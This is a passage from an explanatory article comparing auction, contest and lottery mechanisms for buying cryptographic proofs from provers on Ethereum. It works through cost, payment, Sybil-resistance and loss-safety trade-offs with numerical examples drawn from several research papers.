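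When each bidder's benefit is proportional to its share, the earlier example of one strong bidder and many equal rivals is the worst case. If the highest value is 1, the strongest bidder wins with probability 1 − v*, and every other active bidder has a value above the threshold v*. The winner's average value is therefore at least as high as in that example, where the rivals' values were all close to v*.

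Garimidi and colleagues point out that the guarantee leaves out the bidders' payments. In the worst case, the bids total 1/2 of the maximum value, so the bidders keep only 1/4 of it as profit. In the example with A, B and C, the winner's average value is 5, compared with a maximum of 6, but the provers keep only 2.33 after paying their bids.

In a procurement contest, the guarantee applies to the reward minus the cost of the work, so it limits the cost less tightly when the reward is large. If the reward is 20 times the lowest cost, for example, the guarantee allows the work to cost up to 5.75 times that lowest cost.

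### Dividing the work by stated cost

A buyer can also ask provers for their costs and divide the work directly. Garimidi and colleagues propose giving a prover who states a cost of b_i the share

x_i = b_i^(−α) / (b_1^(−α) + ... + b_n^(−α))

This resembles the power formula, but the exponent is negative, so a prover that states a higher cost gets less work. The shares become equal as α approaches zero, and the cheapest prover's share approaches 100% as α grows without bound. At α = 4, A, B and C get 77%, 15% and 8% of the work, which costs 4.55 in total.

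The formula has a justification as a compromise between low cost and an even spread. If provers state their true costs c_i, the shares minimise the sum of

c_i × x_i^(1 + 1/α)

The extra 1/α in the exponent penalises large shares. At the minimum, moving a little work from one prover to another cannot lower the objective, so c_i × x_i^(1/α) must be the same for every prover. This condition gives the formula for the shares.

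To make truthful statements worthwhile, the buyer pays each prover

b_i × x_i(b_i) + ∫ x_i(t) dt, with t from b_i to infinity

where x_i(t) is the share the prover would get by stating a cost of t. If its true cost is c, the slope of its payoff as b_i rises is (b_i − c) × x_i'(b_i). Since a higher stated cost reduces the share, the slope is positive below c and negative above it. The truth is therefore the best answer, whatever the other provers state.

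The integral is the prover's profit. In the example it is 2.19 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.20 for C, so the buyer pays 7.27 in total. Without a limit on stated costs, the payments are finite only if α is above 1, and they can be very large if a prover's rivals are expensive. The buyer can limit the payments by setting a maximum cost and using only the lowest few bids, but this concentrates the work among fewer provers.

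Garimidi and colleagues prove that, with n provers and α of at least 1, the work costs no more than 1 + (n/α)^(1/α) times the minimum. For 16 provers and α = 4, this bound is 2.41. The true worst case is about 1.48, reached when the other 15 provers cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If they were more expensive, they would get so little work that the total cost would fall.

The main weakness is that a prover can enter many times under different identities. If C enters ten times with a stated cost of 7, its share rises from 8% to 47%. Each extra identity brings C more paid work, whereas in a procurement contest C would have to pay for each extra bid. Garimidi and colleagues also expect the payment formula to confuse bidders, who often fail to bid truthfully even in a second-price auction.

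### Why truthful bidding and an even spread conflict

A better payment formula cannot remove this weakness. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) considers mechanisms that always award the prize, treat all bidders alike, charge nothing to a bidder with a value of zero, and make truthful bidding every bidder's best choice whatever the others do. It proves that the second-price auction, with ties broken at random, is the only such mechanism that is also Sybil-proof. The result also covers a task with a maximum price F, because a prover with cost c is like a bidder with value F − c.

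To see why, suppose that one strong bidder values the prize at u and its n − 1 rivals each value it at a lower amount, v. If the strong bidder does not always win, it can add a bid of v under a false identity. The false identity gets an equal share, 1/n, of the remaining chance of winning and pays at most v times its own chance of winning. The strong bidder therefore gains at least (u − v)/n times the chance that its original bid loses.

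To deter this, its payoff must fall by at least that much whenever a real rival with value v joins. The payoff cannot fall below zero, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, so the strong bidder's chance of winning must come arbitrarily close to 1 as more rivals join. Pan and colleagues use this result to show that the highest bidder must always win, even when there are only two bidders.

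The lottery contest avoids the conflict by giving up truthful bidding. Bidders pay their bids instead of reporting their values, and the best bid depends on what rivals do. Pan and colleagues note that proportional rules of this kind meet all their other conditions if a bid's weight is a convex function of the bid, which for the power formula means that r is at least 1.

### Paying provers the price they ask

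Garimidi and colleagues also consider a simpler payment rule. The buyer divides the work by the same formula but pays each prover the price it asked, in proportion to its share of the work. A prover's payoff is then (b_i − c_i) × x_i. Raising its price by 1% reduces its share by about α(1 − x_i)%, so at the best price

(b_i − c_i)/b_i = 1/(α(1 − x_i))

The left side is the prover's profit margin, so provers with larger shares choose higher margins. Because the margin must be below 1, no prover's share can reach 1 − 1/α. At α = 4, every prover does less than three quarters of the work, however low its costs are, because with a larger share it would always gain by raising its price.

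Exactly one pure equilibrium exists when α is above n/(n − 1). In the example with α = 4, A, B and C ask for 8.10, 9.28 and 10.19, and their shares are 51%, 29% and 20%. A asks for about twice its cost. The work costs 5.19 and the buyer pays 8.86.

The limit on shares can be expensive. With two provers, the more expensive one always does more than 1/α of the work, so the total cost rises without limit as that prover's cost rises. Garimidi and colleagues report that with α = 4 and 16 provers, none more than twice as expensive as the cheapest, the work costs at most 1.4 times the minimum, but their equilibrium formula gives about 1.66 for this case. The reported figure is close to the result for two provers, 1.38.

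The following table compares the mechanisms for costs of 4, 6 and 7, with α = 4 and a contest reward of 10:

| Mechanism | Cost of the work | Buyer's payment | Work done by A, B and C | Do false identities pay? | Can a bidder rule out an average loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse auction, second price | 4.00 | 6.00 | 100%, 0%, 0% | No | Yes |
| Stated costs, truthful payments | 4.55 | 7.27 | 77%, 15%, 8% | Yes | Yes |
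| Procurement contest, r = 1 | 5.00 | 10.00, or 7.33 if the organiser keeps the bids | 56%, 33%, 11% | No | Only by not bidding |
| Stated costs, provers paid what they ask | 5.19 | 8.86 | 51%, 29%, 20% | Yes | Yes |

These figures rest on different assumptions about information, and Garimidi and colleagues warn that their three mechanisms are not directly comparable. With truthful payments, provers don't need to know anything about their rivals. The results for the contest and for paying provers the price they ask assume that everyone knows everyone's costs.

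The results also depend on α and the reward. With a reward of 8, for example, the buyer would pay only 8 in the contest, or 6.67 if the organiser kept the bids, but C would drop out.

### A prize for doing the work

Bahrani and Neuder analyse a prize lottery for Ethereum that has no bids. The buyer announces a prize, any prover can deliver a proof, and the prize goes to one prover drawn at random from those who delivered. This is still an all-pay contest, but provers put in work instead of money.

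Suppose that a proof costs 1 to produce and is worth V to the buyer. In equilibrium, each of many identical provers decides at random whether to work, and they break even on average. The buyer's average payment therefore equals the average number of proofs, m. The chance that nobody delivers is about e^(−m), so the buyer's expected loss is

m + V × e^(−m)

This is lowest at m = ln V. If V = 1,000, the best prize is about 6.9, and about seven provers do the work on average. The chance that no proof arrives is only about one in a thousand, but about six of the seven proofs are unnecessary.

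The lottery needs no deposits, so it is easy to join. Bahrani and Neuder calculate that assigning the work to provers who post deposits costs the buyer less if each can deposit more than V/ln V. In this example, this threshold is about 145 times the cost of a proof.

Bahrani and colleagues later studied what happens when some provers try to cause as much harm as possible, and found that the lottery's worst-case loss is at most twice the lowest achievable. They recommend choosing one prover at random to do the work for certain and asking several backups to work with some probability. The buyer pays a fixed total if any proof arrives, so saboteurs cannot increase the bill by delivering extra proofs.

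For example, suppose 90 of 100 provers are honest and a missing proof would cost 10,000 times as much as producing one. With 99 backups who each work about 7.6% of the time, the worst-case expected loss is about 8.5 times the cost of a proof. This protects the buyer better than relying on one prover, but again duplicates work.

False identities are a problem if a second proof is cheap to make. *An Ethereum Prover Market Proposal* would share the prize equally among everyone who delivers, so no random draw is needed. A reader objected that provers can reuse much of the work on one proof to make another under a different name. If the prize is 6.9 and six rivals deliver, a prover earns 0.99 with one proof and 1.73 with two, so a second proof is profitable if it costs less than 0.74. In response, the author added an alternative in which the buyer chooses one prover with a deposit.

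### Matching many buyers and provers

*Prooφ* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction for many buyers and provers at once. Buyers state the fee they would pay for a proof, and provers state their cost per proof and how many they can produce. The auction matches the highest-paying tasks with the cheapest provers until a prover's cost exceeds the fee. It then drops the last prover matched and pays the others that prover's stated cost.

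In one example, eight buyers offer 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 1 and 1 for a proof. Three provers can produce four, two and two proofs, at costs of 0, 1 and 10 per proof. The cheapest prover makes four proofs and receives 1 for each, while the four buyers who offered 10 pay 9 each. The second prover gets no work, although it could make two proofs worth 9 each at a cost of 1 each. The mechanism gives up these two trades so that provers have a reason to state their true costs.

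The auction spreads work among more provers only when the cheapest ones lack the capacity to do it all. Nobody pays to bid, and an honest prover cannot lose money if it delivers on time. But provers can sometimes gain by using false identities. In another example, a prover increases its profit from 8 to 9 by posing as four extra buyers, and the price for real buyers rises from 2 to 9.

Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the bids so that a prover cannot be sure such a trick will work. The later version of *Prooφ* assumes that provers cheat only if they are certain to gain. A prover willing to take a risk might still cheat if it expected to profit on average.

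### Is the risk of a loss acceptable?

Garimidi and colleagues call a mechanism safe if every bidder has a strategy that can make a profit and never has a negative expected payoff, whatever its rivals do. A prover can achieve this in a reverse auction by asking for more than its cost. No positive bid is safe in a procurement contest. In the lottery version, a prover that values the task at v_i = F − c_i has an average payoff of

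b_i × (v_i / total bids − 1)

A bidder therefore loses money on average whenever the bids total more than its value. In the example, C's value is 3 and the equilibrium total is 2.67, so C makes an average loss if the total is more than 12.5% above equilibrium. A makes one only if the total more than doubles.

The risk is greatest for the weaker provers that the contest is meant to keep in the market. If A and B overbid as much as the average subject in laboratory lotteries, their bids together would exceed C's value, so C would do better to stay out.

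In the contest's favour, a prover cannot lose more than its bid, and it can adjust its bids if the network publishes past results. False identities can also defeat the purpose of spreading the work. If C enters ten times in a mechanism based on stated costs, the buyer appears to have twelve suppliers but depends on only three.

This advantage matters only to a buyer that wants several suppliers and cannot tell them apart. If one supplier is enough, a reverse auction is cheaper, safe and Sybil-proof. If the buyer knows who the suppliers are, it can pay them the prices they ask and stop them from entering twice. Garimidi and colleagues suggest that such a mechanism may also be good enough when the provers are a small, identifiable group, or when deposits make false identities costly.

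They leave open whether any procurement mechanism can be Sybil-proof and safe while also spreading the work in equilibrium. Pan and colleagues show that more is possible under a weaker standard, which requires only that nobody expects to gain from false identities when all the other bidders are honest. A truthful mechanism can meet this standard by drawing the winner from all bidders whose values exceed a threshold, and holding an auction if no bidder's value does. Honest bidders never pay more than their chance of winning is worth to them. But the protection against false identities assumes that bidders do not know their rivals' values, which may be unrealistic in a market that publishes its bids and repeats the same auction many times.
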